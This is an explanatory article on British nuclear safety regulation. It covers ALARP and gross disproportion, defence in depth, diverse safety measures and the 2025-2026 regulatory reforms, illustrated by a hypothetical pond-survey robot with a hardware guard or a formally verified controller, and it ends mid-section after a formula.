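# One risk-reduction measure or two diverse ones: ALARP, defence in depth and the structure of a safety case

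## A robot in a nuclear storage pond and two ways to stop a collision

British health and safety law requires anyone whose work puts people at risk to reduce that risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers more often speak of risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* uses the two phrases for the same duty. (BAT, "best available techniques", is the corresponding standard for environmental protection.) An operator may stop adding protection, even if the risk could be reduced further, once the next addition would take money, time and trouble far out of proportion to the risk it would remove. UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, says the disproportion must be gross.

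A measure is anything an operator adds to make a hazard less likely or less harmful, such as a fence or an alarm. One good measure is enough to reduce some risks to ALARP. Other risks need a second measure that works in a different way, and the operator then has to show that the two are adequate together.

This is shown in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. In the British nuclear industry the argument commonly takes the form of a tree of claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). The top of the tree is a claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as that a robot is adequately safe to map a pond. An argument beneath it gives reasons for believing the claim. Those reasons rest on narrower claims, which are supported in the same way down to the evidence of test reports, analyses and design documents.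 A reader starts at the top and asks at each node what else would have to be true. In *Assurance cases*, from the Californian research institute SRI, each step of reasoning is a conjunction, meaning that the lower claims together entail the one above. If any of them is false, the claim above loses its support.

### The pond and the robot

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a worked example of a safety case for a robot that relies partly on artificial intelligence and surveys a storage pond on a British nuclear site. Anderson and Dennis are computer scientists at the University of Manchester. The case is a set of linked web pages, one for each node of the tree, which Anderson posted in May 2022 as *Safety Case Framework for Autonomous Robotics for Nuclear*. The pages belong to RAIN (Robotics and AI for Nuclear), the research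 hub behind the work, which calls the case a "strawman", a draft for others to criticise. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and Sellafield Ltd, the operator of the Sellafield nuclear site, contributed input and comments. This did not amount to approval, and there was no robot for ONR to approve.

Anderson and Dennis had no suitable deployment at hand, so they used a hypothetical robot based very loosely on a real vehicle, the A2I2 Lilypad. Much of the evidence is hypothetical too, and many nodes are placeholders. For example, two claims and three arguments cite RAIN's *Evidence E1.2.2.1.9 Operating Methodology*, which has nothing beneath it. Elsewhere Anderson leaves blanks for the depth of the survey and the make of the hardware. Nobody has measured the numbers in the case, so they are best read as targets that a real design would have to meet.

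The pond holds spent reactor fuel under more than 10 metres of water, and the people who will clear it need to know what is in it and where. Anderson explains the choice of a robot in RAIN's *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP)*, the node that sums up the whole case. Sediment makes a camera hung from a crane ineffective. A robot with lidar (laser ranging), sonar and a camera could map the whole pond, so workers could go straight to the places that matter most and spend less time near the water. The operator could also leave the poolside while the robot works. But the robot might break down and become radioactive waste. It might hit the stored material, or hit the pond wall and let contaminated water escape, and its propellers might splash water up to a metre beyond the edge. Anderson adds that a crane gripper operated without a clear view could do at least as much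 damage as a collision.

Anderson and Dennis develop their argument using the case of a collision between the robot and either the pond structure or its contents. They estimate that a collision would give a worker on the site a dose of less than 2 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose that expresses the long-term risk to health). They expect no dose to the public, because little water would escape and a bund, a containing wall around the pond, would hold it. Anderson also assumes that only water from the top 5 centimetres would escape. These estimates come from general experience of such ponds, and the company that holds the site licence would normally supply its own.

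Each node in the tree has a letter for its kind (C for claim, A for argument, E for evidence) and a number that gains one place with each level down. Near the top, RAIN's *Argument A1.2.2 All relevant safety requirements have been identified* has four claims beneath it: that the operator knows every hazard and has a strategy for each, that the safety requirements are correct, that the robot meets them, and that a proper management system governs its use. All four have to hold, because meeting the wrong requirements doesn't make the robot safer. RAIN's claim *Hazard 1 is mitigated and managed (Collision)* is several levels further down and has three arguments beneath it. One concerns a planned recovery operation if protection fails. The other two, Method 1 and Method 2, are different ways of preventing the collision.

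### Method 1, the guard

A guard is a protective device separate from the system that drives the robot. This one consists of whiskers all round the vehicle. When a whisker touches an obstacle, it trips a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. A robot without propeller power is in its safe state, the condition the designer wants it to be in after a failure. Under RAIN's argument *Design and implementation of the Collision Avoidance guard is adequate*, the guard also enters that state if it or the control system loses power.

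A robot that moves too fast would hit the wall before the guard could react, so the guard depends on a speed limit. A magnet on the propeller shaft passes a sensor, a simple counter registers the pulses, and the motors lose power if the pulses come too quickly. RAIN's argument *The guard is simple* rests on the absence of software, the small number of well-understood parts, and tests that cover all of them.

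Anderson and Dennis acknowledge that the guard is crude. A cleverer robot would steer round the obstacle or back away, whereas this one stops dead, and somebody then needs a plan for getting it moving again. But the crude design is predictable, since an engineer can analyse a switch and a relay completely and give a firm figure for their reliability. The robot's ordinary navigation still has to be reasonably good, because if the guard had to act every day, its parts would wear out and the operator would be tempted to ignore it or switch it off.

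### Method 2, the verified controller

Here the safety measure is the robot's own steering. RAIN's *Other O1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.3 Assumptions* lists the four parts of this measure: an image classifier, a collision sensor, decision software and a motor controller.

The image classifier is a machine-learning component that recognises what the camera shows, and the robot also uses it for other jobs. Anderson and Dennis place no safety claim on it because they judge that no one can yet justify a claim for such a component. They place the claim on the collision sensor, an ultrasonic or lidar device with conventional software that engineers can develop and test by established methods. Both devices feed a "1-out-of-2" vote, in which a warning from either is enough to make the robot turn away. If the classifier misses a wall that the sensor detects, it therefore cannot cancel the sensor's warning.

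The decision software then repeatedly takes in the sensor readings, finds a rule whose conditions they satisfy, and carries out that rule's action. To avoid an obstacle, it keeps one propeller turning and reverses the other, which swings the robot round. The rules are written in Gwendolen, a programming language for software agents. A small set of explicit rules can be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that the program has a required property in every situation it can reach. A model checker does this by running the actual code through all its possible states.

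The proof has limits, and Anderson and Dennis state most of them. With more than about 100,000 states, a check could take over a day, and Anderson's rule of thumb sets the limit at roughly 16 events and actions combined. (The wording is "that sum to the power of 2", but the figures fit only if it means two to the power of the sum, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536 and 16² is 256.) Anderson and Dennis also know of no model checker for actual code that can express a deadline, so the proof can establish that the robot will turn but not that it will turn soon enough. They would add a timer and runtime monitors, which are separate programs that check the software as it runs and stop the robot if it takes too long to act. No model checker covers the translation of the requirements. In RAIN's argument *Symbolic AI*, people translate them by hand from structured English, once into the program and once into the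 model used to check it, so a misunderstanding could pass into both.

Anderson and Dennis are "reasonably certain" that an operator could use the guard today. They thought the controller feasible in the medium term if somebody developed the tools, because the verification software was an academic product that depended on Java, and a safety engineer would want a language and operating system built for critical work. Dennis has since worked with other colleagues on a real robot, where the 2023 one was hypothetical. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a verified Gwendolen agent on a wheeled inspection robot, with one rule, to stop at once if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. They proved that the agent obeys the rule and tested the whole system in simulation and in the laboratory. But their agent only stops the robot, as the guard does, and the proof doesn't cover the processing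 of sensor data or the underlying robot software. They also used the same academic tools, so the controller is closer to practical use than it was in 2023 but still lacks the tools that Anderson and Dennis said it needed.

### Protection in layers

Engineers have several terms for having more than one safeguard between a hazard and an accident, and the robot example illustrates each of them.

Defence in depth means successive levels of protection, as independent of one another as practicable, so that if one level fails, the next compensates. At the pond, ordinary navigation keeps the robot away from the walls. If navigation fails, the guard cuts the power. If the robot still damages the wall, the bund contains the water that leaks out.

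Redundancy means having more than one item, identical or different, that can perform the same function. The guard's switches and relays are redundant. Anderson arranges them one-out-of-four, so any one of four channels can stop the propellers by itself. Diversity is redundancy using items that differ in ways that make a shared failure less likely. The collision sensor and the image classifier are diverse because one measures the echo of a pulse and the other interprets a picture. Cloudy water can obscure a camera's view without affecting an ultrasonic sensor.

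Segregation separates items by distance or barriers so that one event does not disable them all. In RAIN's argument *The SIS, of which the SIF is part, is adequately safe* (SIS means safety instrumented system, and SIF means safety instrumented function), the decision software and the image classifier are in separate compartments. An optical link carries the signal between them and keeps an electrical fault on one side from reaching the other.

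All these precautions are meant to guard against common cause failure, which ONR defines as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components through a single event or cause. If the guard's four microswitches came from one badly sealed batch, water would get into all of them, and having four would help very little. Whole measures can fail together in the same way, and the guard and the controller share some parts, including the power supply.

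### The claimed figures

A demand is an occasion on which a measure has to act. For the guard, a demand arises when navigation has failed and the robot is about to hit something. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the measure then fails to act. If every failure on demand leads to an accident, the two numbers multiply:

accidents per year = demands per year × pfd

Anderson allows up to two collision demands a year. The claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the guard, or one failure in 10,000 demands, and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the verified controller.

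| Measure | Demands a year | Claimed pfd | Collision accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | up to 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ (one in 5,000 years) |
| Verified controller | up to 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ (one in about 1,700 years) |

The totals in RAIN's summary node are twice as large, 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻³, because they cover two hazards, collision and propeller splash, with up to two demands a year from each. They are in an unusual unit, "pdfy", which probably stands for "probability of dangerous failure per year". In RAIN's argument *Collision Method 1 Using an Engineered SSC* (an SSC is a structure, system or component), a limit of 2 pdfy on the control system means that it will place a demand on the guard no more than twice a year. A figure in pdfy is therefore a yearly rate, unlike a pfd, which is the probability of failure per demand.

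Anderson does not always keep pfd and pdfy apart. The controller's figure starts from 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the collision sensor, as a pfd, and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the decision software with its monitors, in pdfy. Both parts must work, so their failure probabilities roughly add, giving 2 × 10⁻⁴, which Anderson rounds up "conservatively" to 3 × 10⁻⁴ without itemising the rest. Anderson gives the result in pdfy but multiplies it by four demands a year to get the total, which makes sense only if it is a pfd.

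The source of the numbers is a more serious question. The sensor and software figures are what Anderson calls process-based claims, which rest on how rigorously engineers would develop and check the parts rather than on a count of failures in use. The figure of two demands a year has even weaker support. Anderson says that the image classifier's failure rate drives it in the case for the controller. So although no safety claim rests on the classifier's warnings, the calculation still depends on the classifier not failing too often. If it let the robot run at the wall twenty times a year, both accident rates would be ten times higher. Anderson also leaves out ageing and any other activity that might add demands, and notes that a real safety case would have to include them.

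Anderson considers the guard's pfd of 10⁻⁴ difficult to attain, even with the design's four channels where one would do. Its components already meet the highest of the four safety integrity levels in the international standard for such equipment. Anderson suggests answering any challenge to the figure by adding a short-range analogue sonar, pointing in the direction of travel, which would also cut the propeller power. If the guard achieved only 10⁻³, collision accidents would occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ a year, more than three times the rate claimed for the controller. The guard's advantage in the table is therefore too uncertain to decide between the two. The better reasons for choosing it are that engineers can build it now and understand every part of it.

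### One method or both

Anderson takes the risk to be tolerable with either method if the dose is below 2 mSv. Above that dose, the controller might need reinforcement, either from a timer that cuts the propeller power if the software has not avoided the obstacle in time or from the guard. A cautious designer might want both. Anderson concedes in RAIN's summary node that, even below 2 mSv, ONR might regard the guard as a "practicable" addition to the controller. If ONR did, the operator could not justify omitting a second measure just by showing a low dose and a respectable pfd.

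Anderson and Dennis nevertheless think an operator is unlikely to need both methods to show that the collision risk is ALARP. If the operator does not need both, they write, "one could be deleted". If it did need both, to show defence in depth and diversity, the two separate arguments would have to be restructured into one set of claims, arguments and evidence. They do not settle how an operator would tell whether it needs both methods, or what the single argument would have to contain.

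## How an ALARP judgement decides whether one measure is enough

Whether the pond robot needs one measure or both depends on a legal test that the Court of Appeal set out in 1949, after a death in a coal mine.

### *Edwards v National Coal Board*

Joseph Edwards, a worker at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. The rock had looked strong, but it had a hidden flaw and nobody had supported it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure, unless this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that if it had to support this roadway, it would have to do the same for every roadway in every mine, which would cost too much.

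The court disagreed. The Board had to support only the roadways that needed it, and it had never assessed which those were. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident, an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave a measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

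This test favours safety, because the owner has to prove the disproportion and has to fit a measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. The owner also has to weigh a particular measure against a particular danger, so the operator of a pond robot could not refuse to fit the guard by arguing that guards for every machine on the site would cost too much.

ONR applies the same test to nuclear sites. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR's guide for inspectors (current issue October 2025), summarises the test as two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why should the operator not do it? ONR wants the answers mainly as reasoned argument, supported by figures where they help. If the operator and ONR still disagree, a court may have to decide.

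### Options, starting with the safest

An operator needs a list of options before it can say what more it could do. The industry calls listing and comparing these options "optioneering". ONR expects optioneering to be most thorough where a risk is new or complex and where no established practice covers it, as with a software-steered robot in a fuel pond. The list should include partial options and combinations. Inspectors look for a study that begins with the safest option, and the operator should choose the safest option or combination that is reasonably practicable.

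The published case for the pond already contains most of such a list. The operator could use a camera on a crane instead of a robot, or fit the robot with the guard alone, the guard and the extra sonar that Anderson suggests, the controller alone, the controller and the backup timer, or the guard and the controller together. An operator who starts at the safe end of the list starts with both measures and has to justify removing one. Anderson and Dennis start at the other end, with two methods that are each meant to be enough. The costs and benefits are the same either way, but an operator who starts with one method may never explain why the other is missing.

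ONR also ranks kinds of measure. It prefers removing a hazard to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Among controls, it prefers robust engineering to instructions for staff. Both of the robot's methods are engineered controls, so they rank equally, and both rank above a rule that operators must stay away from the poolside.

ONR accepts that an operator may fit a simple measure first and a more complete one later. Since the guard is feasible now and the controller still lacks tools, an operator could start with the guard and reconsider the controller when the tools exist. The duty to reduce risk lasts as long as the activity does, so a measure that is unreasonable now may become reasonable later.

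Anderson says in the summary node on the Autonomy and Verification website that this work has been done. According to Anderson, option studies considered all solutions and found that any further measure would take a disproportionate amount of money and time, and the time would be better spent clearing the pond, whose contents are themselves a hazard. This kind of argument is legitimate, because ONR expects an operator to compare the extra risk of decommissioning work with the risk of leaving things as they are. A second measure that delayed the survey by a year would leave the fuel where it is for another year. But Anderson gives no costs or delays in the node, so a reader cannot check the conclusion. The operator also could not rely only on the survey being short, because ONR doesn't generally accept a brief exposure as sufficient justification for a higher risk.

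### Relevant good practice

An operator can often skip much of this analysis by following relevant good practice, which means the controls that ONR accepts as normally enough to reduce a given kind of risk to ALARP. The operator has to show that the practice is relevant, meaning that it suits the circumstances. Best practice may go further than the law requires, and ONR tells its inspectors that they should not normally consider it.

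Among sources of good practice, courts give the most weight to approved codes of practice, which have a special legal status, then to guidance published by regulators, then to other written sources such as international standards, and last to unwritten industry custom. No statute mentions relevant good practice, so an operator may do something else if it can show that the alternative reduces the risk to ALARP. ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice gives.

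Good practice can therefore determine whether one measure is enough before anyone weighs the costs. If accepted practice for a hazard is to use two different measures, as it is where safety rules set a fixed threshold for diversity, an operator with only one has to show that it protects people as well as two would. If accepted practice is a single measure, the operator has a good reason to stop at one.

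The robot falls between these cases. Good practice covers most of the guard's parts, because switches and relays have long-established standards. Standards also cover the controller's collision sensor, but there is little for a formally verified agent that steers a vehicle. In new or unusual circumstances, ONR treats good practice as only the starting point for a fuller demonstration, so the operator still has to answer the second question and explain why it should not do more.

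### What counts as a cost

The sacrifice includes the purchase, installation and training needed to add the measure, and any profit lost while the plant is shut. ONR warns against inflating it. If an operator can fit a device during a planned shutdown, only the extra days of shutdown count. For the guard, the sacrifice might fairly include the whiskers and relays, their testing, and the survey time lost when the guard stops the robot unnecessarily. ONR also expects the operator to consider any new risk that a measure introduces.

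Costs and risks that fall on other organisations don't count in an ALARP judgement. For example, a company cannot refuse a measure because of what it would cost the company running a neighbouring site.

It also doesn't matter whether the operator can afford the measure. ONR holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size or resources. Otherwise a struggling company could lawfully expose its workers to a danger that a rich one would have to remove. ONR does allow a little flexibility, since an operator's need to prioritise its work can sometimes count as part of the time or trouble.

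Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, gave at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, he suggested that the cost might have to be up to three times the benefit. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher.

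### Tolerable does not mean ALARP

HSE sorts risks into three bands. An unacceptable risk is too high even by the standards of people in the most dangerous jobs, such as offshore fishing. A broadly acceptable risk is comparable to crossing the road or taking a train. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and society is willing to live with them for some benefit. ONR turns the bands into nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable.

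The bands mostly determine how much attention ONR gives a risk, but the legal duty to reduce it applies in all three. A risk can be unacceptable and yet ALARP if the operator has already done everything reasonable, and it can also be broadly acceptable without being ALARP. For example, if a spare £20 switch would halve an already small risk and the operator has not bothered to fit it, the operator has no good answer to ONR's second question.

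When a risk is broadly acceptable, ONR will not usually press for further improvement, although the operator's duty is unchanged. For risks in the middle band, ONR's involvement depends on the size of the risk and the quality of the safety case.

Anderson argues separately that the robot's risk is tolerable, because it falls in the low-severity region of a risk graph, and that it is ALARP, because the option studies found no further measure worth taking. The low dose is direct evidence that the risk is tolerable. It supports the ALARP claim only by making the benefit of another measure small, and the operator still has to compare that benefit with the measure's cost.

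### What a second measure is worth at the pond

A second measure can prevent only the accidents that the first would let through. Its value therefore depends on which measure is already in place. The most that an operator could have to spend on it each year is:

ceiling = demands per year × pfd of the first measure × harm per accident × disproportion factor

This is an upper bound because it assumes that the second measure never fails and that every demand the first measure misses ends in a collision.

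To express the harm in pounds, the operator needs a value for preventing a death and a figure for the cancer risk from radiation. ONR notes that money values for harm are available but gives none. The calculation below uses £2 million per death prevented and a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert of dose. Both are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the result is proportional to each.

If a collision gives one worker the full 2 mSv (0.002 sieverts), the chance of a fatal cancer is 0.002 × 5%, or one in 10,000. The harm from one collision is therefore valued at £2 million ÷ 10,000, or £200. The next table assumes two collision demands a year and uses Anderson's claimed pfds and Locke's factor of three for workers.

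| Measure already in place | Collisions a year | Harm a year | Ceiling for the next measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | £400 | £1,200 a year |
| Verified controller | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | £0.12 | £0.36 a year |
| Guard | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | £0.04 | £0.12 a year |

If the guard were the robot's only protection, it could justify spending almost £1,200 a year. If a working controller were already in place, adding the guard could justify 36p a year. If the guard were already in place, adding the controller could justify 12p a year, a third as much, because the guard is claimed to let through a third as many collisions as the controller. Anderson's totals also cover propeller splash, and including it would double these amounts without changing the conclusion.

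The result holds even if the claimed reliability is badly wrong. If the controller failed once in every 10 demands, rather than three times in 10,000, the ceiling for adding the guard would still be only £120 a year. A larger dose also makes little difference. At 20 mSv, the top of the range in which Anderson would consider adding the timer or the guard, the ceiling with the claimed pfd is £3.60 a year, which would not pay for a timer. So a cost-benefit calculation of this kind cannot be the reason for drawing a line at 2 mSv.

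The severity of the accident matters far more. Suppose each collision killed one member of the public, which Anderson does not expect. The harm per collision would be £2 million instead of £200, and the factor would be ten, which Locke gives for higher public risks, instead of three. With the controller in place, the ceiling for adding the guard would be 6 × 10⁻⁴ × £2 million × 10, or £12,000 a year. The robot and its claimed reliability would be the same, but the operator would find it hard to argue that the cost of a few switches and relays was grossly disproportionate. If the risk to the public were high enough to be unacceptable, the operator could not use this calculation to justify leaving it at that level.

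The calculation for the worker also counts only one person's dose. After a collision, the operator might have to recover a contaminated robot, clean up leaked water, repair the pond wall and postpone the survey. If that cost £1 million, the controller's remaining collisions would add £600 a year to the expected loss, before any disproportion factor. Even a £10,000 recovery would add £6 a year, more than 16 times the 36p. ONR says that the calculation should usually include clean-up and wider economic harm when an accident has effects off the site. When the effects stay on the site, the operator pays for them and so has a commercial reason to avoid them, whatever the law requires.

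### Why the sum does not settle the matter

ONR does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most ALARP demonstrations, and will not accept one as the whole argument. An operator cannot use it to excuse poor engineering, and should not use it to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably as good or better. These limits make sense for the robot because nobody has measured the pfds used in the calculation, and a precise result can hide how little anyone knows about the controller.

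Anderson concedes that ONR might see the guard as a "practicable" addition to the controller even below 2 mSv, and so evidently expects ONR to look beyond such a calculation. No guard could be justified at 36p a year, so ONR would need other grounds. For example, an inspector who doubted the evidence for the controller might well ask for the simpler guard.

The operator could reply that a measure can be practicable without being reasonably practicable, so the fact that someone could fit a guard does not prove that the law requires one. The operator would still have to show how much money and time the guard would take, what new problems it might cause, and why the evidence for the controller is good enough on its own. An operator who had chosen the guard and left out the controller would have an easier task, since nobody can yet build the controller to a nuclear standard.

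### The dispute over excessive caution

If operators add measures mainly because a regulator might ask for them, some of those measures will cost far more than they are worth. Many people in the British nuclear industry think this has happened. In January 2025 the prime minister commissioned a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. In its final report that November, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the Taskforce said that regulators frequently make costly decisions that are out of proportion to the actual risk. It also blamed the industry, much of which is close to a monopoly and so has little financial reason to challenge those decisions. It wanted the government, instead of individual regulators, to define the tolerable level of risk.

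The Taskforce also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test from *Edwards*. Under the proposal, quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, new regulations would make the test whether a measure is "proportionate", considering the level of risk from several angles. The idea has some judicial support. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", since the Act requires only what is reasonably practicable.

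Two days after the review, the UK government published *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles it had drawn up with the industry and its regulators. The principles do not change the law or add requirements. They mainly concern how much proof an operator needs. *Ways of Working* treats reducing risk to ALARP as different from minimising it at any cost. If the possible harm would be hard to distinguish from the risks of everyday life, that should help the operator and the regulator agree when "enough evidence is enough". They should also watch for cautious assumptions that pile up in an analysis until it no longer reflects the real danger.

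The pond case contains several such assumptions. Anderson rounds the controller's pfd up and uses a deliberately high dose, and the sum above treats every missed demand as a collision. The ceiling is still only pence a year, so the principles would support a short argument for stopping at one measure, provided the dose estimate is sound. They also allow an operator to use judgement and order-of-magnitude estimates instead of detailed analysis.

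The UK government's full response to the review, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), accepts all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations. Minhinick observes, in a legal commentary of the same title, that the government accepted them in principle and will not carry out every one exactly as proposed. Gross disproportion appears to be an example. The government said that it would define the term in legislation instead of replacing it, consult by summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year. The definition will need care, because the government's own summary of the case law describes a benefit that is not grossly disproportionate to the cost, whereas in *Edwards* the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

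The UK government also promised that a panel of experts would define the tolerability bands for the nuclear sector by June 2026. The government objected in particular to ONR's target of 0.02 mSv for public dose, which it called overly conservative when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. The worst dose from the robot's collision is below that yearly average. The panel was not to change the legal dose limits or the standard assumption that any dose, however small, carries some risk.

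ONR has supported the reforms while defending its role. In its evidence to the Taskforce, ONR (2025) stressed the importance of independent and robust assessment. Replying to the final report, ONR (2025) said it was ready to remove unnecessary burdens while keeping rigorous safety standards. ONR also blamed some of the trouble on misunderstanding. Its *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) reports that ONR set up a policy team to correct mistaken ideas about relevant good practice among inspectors and industry.

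Critics outside the industry questioned the diagnosis itself. *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025) said that the Taskforce's interim report claimed to have evidence but presented none. That objection came two months before the final report, but it points to a real difficulty. When a measure prevents a rare accident, the record doesn't show it, so it is hard to show from the record that regulators have demanded too many measures. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, asks how far the reforms might weaken regulatory independence and established principles of administrative law.

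Progress has been slower than the government planned. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported an assessment by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, at the end of September. It found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and some of the promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. In November, Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, still gave the end of 2027 as the government's target for the whole overhaul. Until new legislation takes effect, operators have to apply gross disproportion as the courts have interpreted it.

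ONR's own guidance is changing sooner. In July 2026 ONR (2026) opened a consultation on its Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge safety cases, with proposals on the risk framework and on programmable safety systems. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. ONR has also published a policy on relevant good practice. Wangmo reports that the policy emphasises that the law does not prescribe such practice. Who decides what counts as good practice is unsettled. ONR says in its 2025 guide that regulators determine it for their own decisions, while the government wants operators to identify it, looking at other high-hazard industries as they do so.

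For the robot, a change in accepted practice could matter more than a new definition of gross disproportion. Suppose the law no longer required operators to spend more on a measure than its benefit was worth, which would reduce Locke's factors to one. The spending ceiling for adding the guard to the controller would fall from 36p to 12p a year, and no operator would decide differently. In the example with a public death, the ceiling would fall from £12,000 to £1,200, which might well change the decision. But if accepted practice for robots in fuel ponds came to include a separate guard, an operator relying on the controller alone would have to show that it was just as safe, however small the guard's calculated benefit.

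## When safety rules call for a second, diverse measure

For the more dangerous faults on a nuclear site, accepted practice already includes a second measure. ONR's engineering rules identify these faults by how large a dose they could give and how often they occur, and an operator can apply the rules before weighing any costs. ONR also limits how reliable an operator may assume any single system to be.

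### Five levels of defence in depth

Nuclear engineers usually divide defence in depth into five levels. The aims below follow ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors. The last column gives a rough equivalent of each level at the pond.

| Level | Aim | At the pond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failure through design | A slow robot with dependable navigation |
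| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | An alarm when the robot leaves its route |
| 3 | Control the faults that the design allows for, so that they do not become accidents | The guard |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those faults and limit the consequences | The bund, if the wall leaks |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | Emergency response on and off the site |

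The two methods are not equally independent of the levels around them. ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) distinguishes a safety system, which acts only in response to a fault, from a safety-related system, which does an operational job and also benefits safety. The guard is a safety system. The verified controller is closer to a safety-related system, because it steers the robot all day and is also supposed to prevent the collision when something goes wrong. Anderson concedes that the decision software is part of the overall control system and not independent of it. One error in that software could therefore both send the robot towards the wall and stop it from turning away.

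ONR expects a graded approach to defence in depth, with less protection where less can go wrong, so the five levels do not require five measures against every hazard. An operator therefore needs more specific rules to tell whether one measure at level 3 is enough.

### Which faults the strict rules cover

Design basis analysis has the strictest rules. Engineers assume that a fault has happened and check that the protection copes with it, using cautious assumptions and fixed rules instead of calculating a risk. ONR normally lets an operator leave out of this analysis any fault that occurs less than about once in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year), or that would not give a dose above the Basic Safety Level even if the protection failed.

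That level depends on how often the fault occurs. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, gives these values:

| Fault frequency a year | Basic Safety Level on site | Basic Safety Level off site |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻³ | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

The robot may head for a wall twice a year, so the top row applies. Anderson estimates a dose of under 2 mSv for a worker and none for the public, both below the figures in that row.

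### The single failure criterion

A safety function specifies what the protection has to achieve, such as keeping the robot from hitting the wall, but not how. Under the single failure criterion, the measures that provide a safety function should still provide it after any single random failure within them. Engineers assume that the worst such failure has already happened, while as much equipment is out of service for maintenance as the operating rules permit.

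An operator can often meet the criterion with identical items. If one of the guard's four channels sticks, another can still cut the power. The criterion therefore leads to redundancy, but not necessarily to diversity or a second measure.

The controller would have trouble meeting it. In the node *Argument A1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4.1*, Anderson says that the robot has no diverse means of making decisions or controlling the motors, and relies on formal verification instead. But a proof about software doesn't prevent a processor from failing. The runtime monitors would catch some failures, but they use the same sensors as the decision software, so they would not detect a wall that the sensors had missed.

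Anderson avoids the problem by saying that the criterion does not apply, because the operator will deploy the robot only where the dose is below the Basic Safety Level. This agrees with ONR's guidance, which ties the criterion to design basis analysis. However, the node above this argument, *Claim C1.2.2.3.3.4.4.3.2.1.1.4*, is that the equipment complies with the criterion. The claim should instead be that the criterion does not apply, since an exemption does not show compliance.

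The exemption also covers only this robot in this pond. In a pond with more contaminated water, the same collision might give a dose above 20 mSv, in which case the operator would need an operating rule to keep the robot out.

### Why a single system has a cut-off

If each of four channels fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 100 million demands. In a real device, a common cause failure of all four is far more likely than that.

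Engineers therefore set a cut-off, the lowest pfd that an operator may claim for a single system, however much internal redundancy or diversity it has. ONR gives a typical range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ and expects very strong justification for anything lower. In the design basis guide, 10⁻⁵ is the limit for a simple system, and claims for a complex or novel one, such as software-operated equipment, should be more modest. ONR says that even 10⁻⁴ would be hard to substantiate.

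If an operator needs a lower pfd than the cut-off allows, adding channels to the same system won't help. Suppose a collision were so harmful that the operator had to keep it to one in a million years. With two demands a year, the protection would need a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the lowest usual cut-off. The operator would have to reduce the number of demands, make the collision less harmful or add a second system. Two systems with pfds of 10⁻³ and 5 × 10⁻⁴ would reach the target if they failed independently.

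The robot has no such target, so the cut-off doesn't require a second measure, but it does cast doubt on the claimed figures. Anderson and ONR both regard the guard's 10⁻⁴ as difficult. The controller's 3 × 10⁻⁴ is less ambitious, but the controller is new and depends on software, so an inspector might not accept a figure below 10⁻³.

### Frequent faults

ONR calls a fault frequent if it occurs more than once in 1,000 years (10⁻³ a year). For these faults the operator generally needs at least two diverse systems.

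The reason lies in how far design basis analysis extends. At high-hazard facilities, engineers typically stop applying it to sequences of events rarer than 10⁻⁷ a year. The sequence of interest here is a fault followed by the failure of the first measure:

sequence frequency = fault frequency × pfd of the first measure

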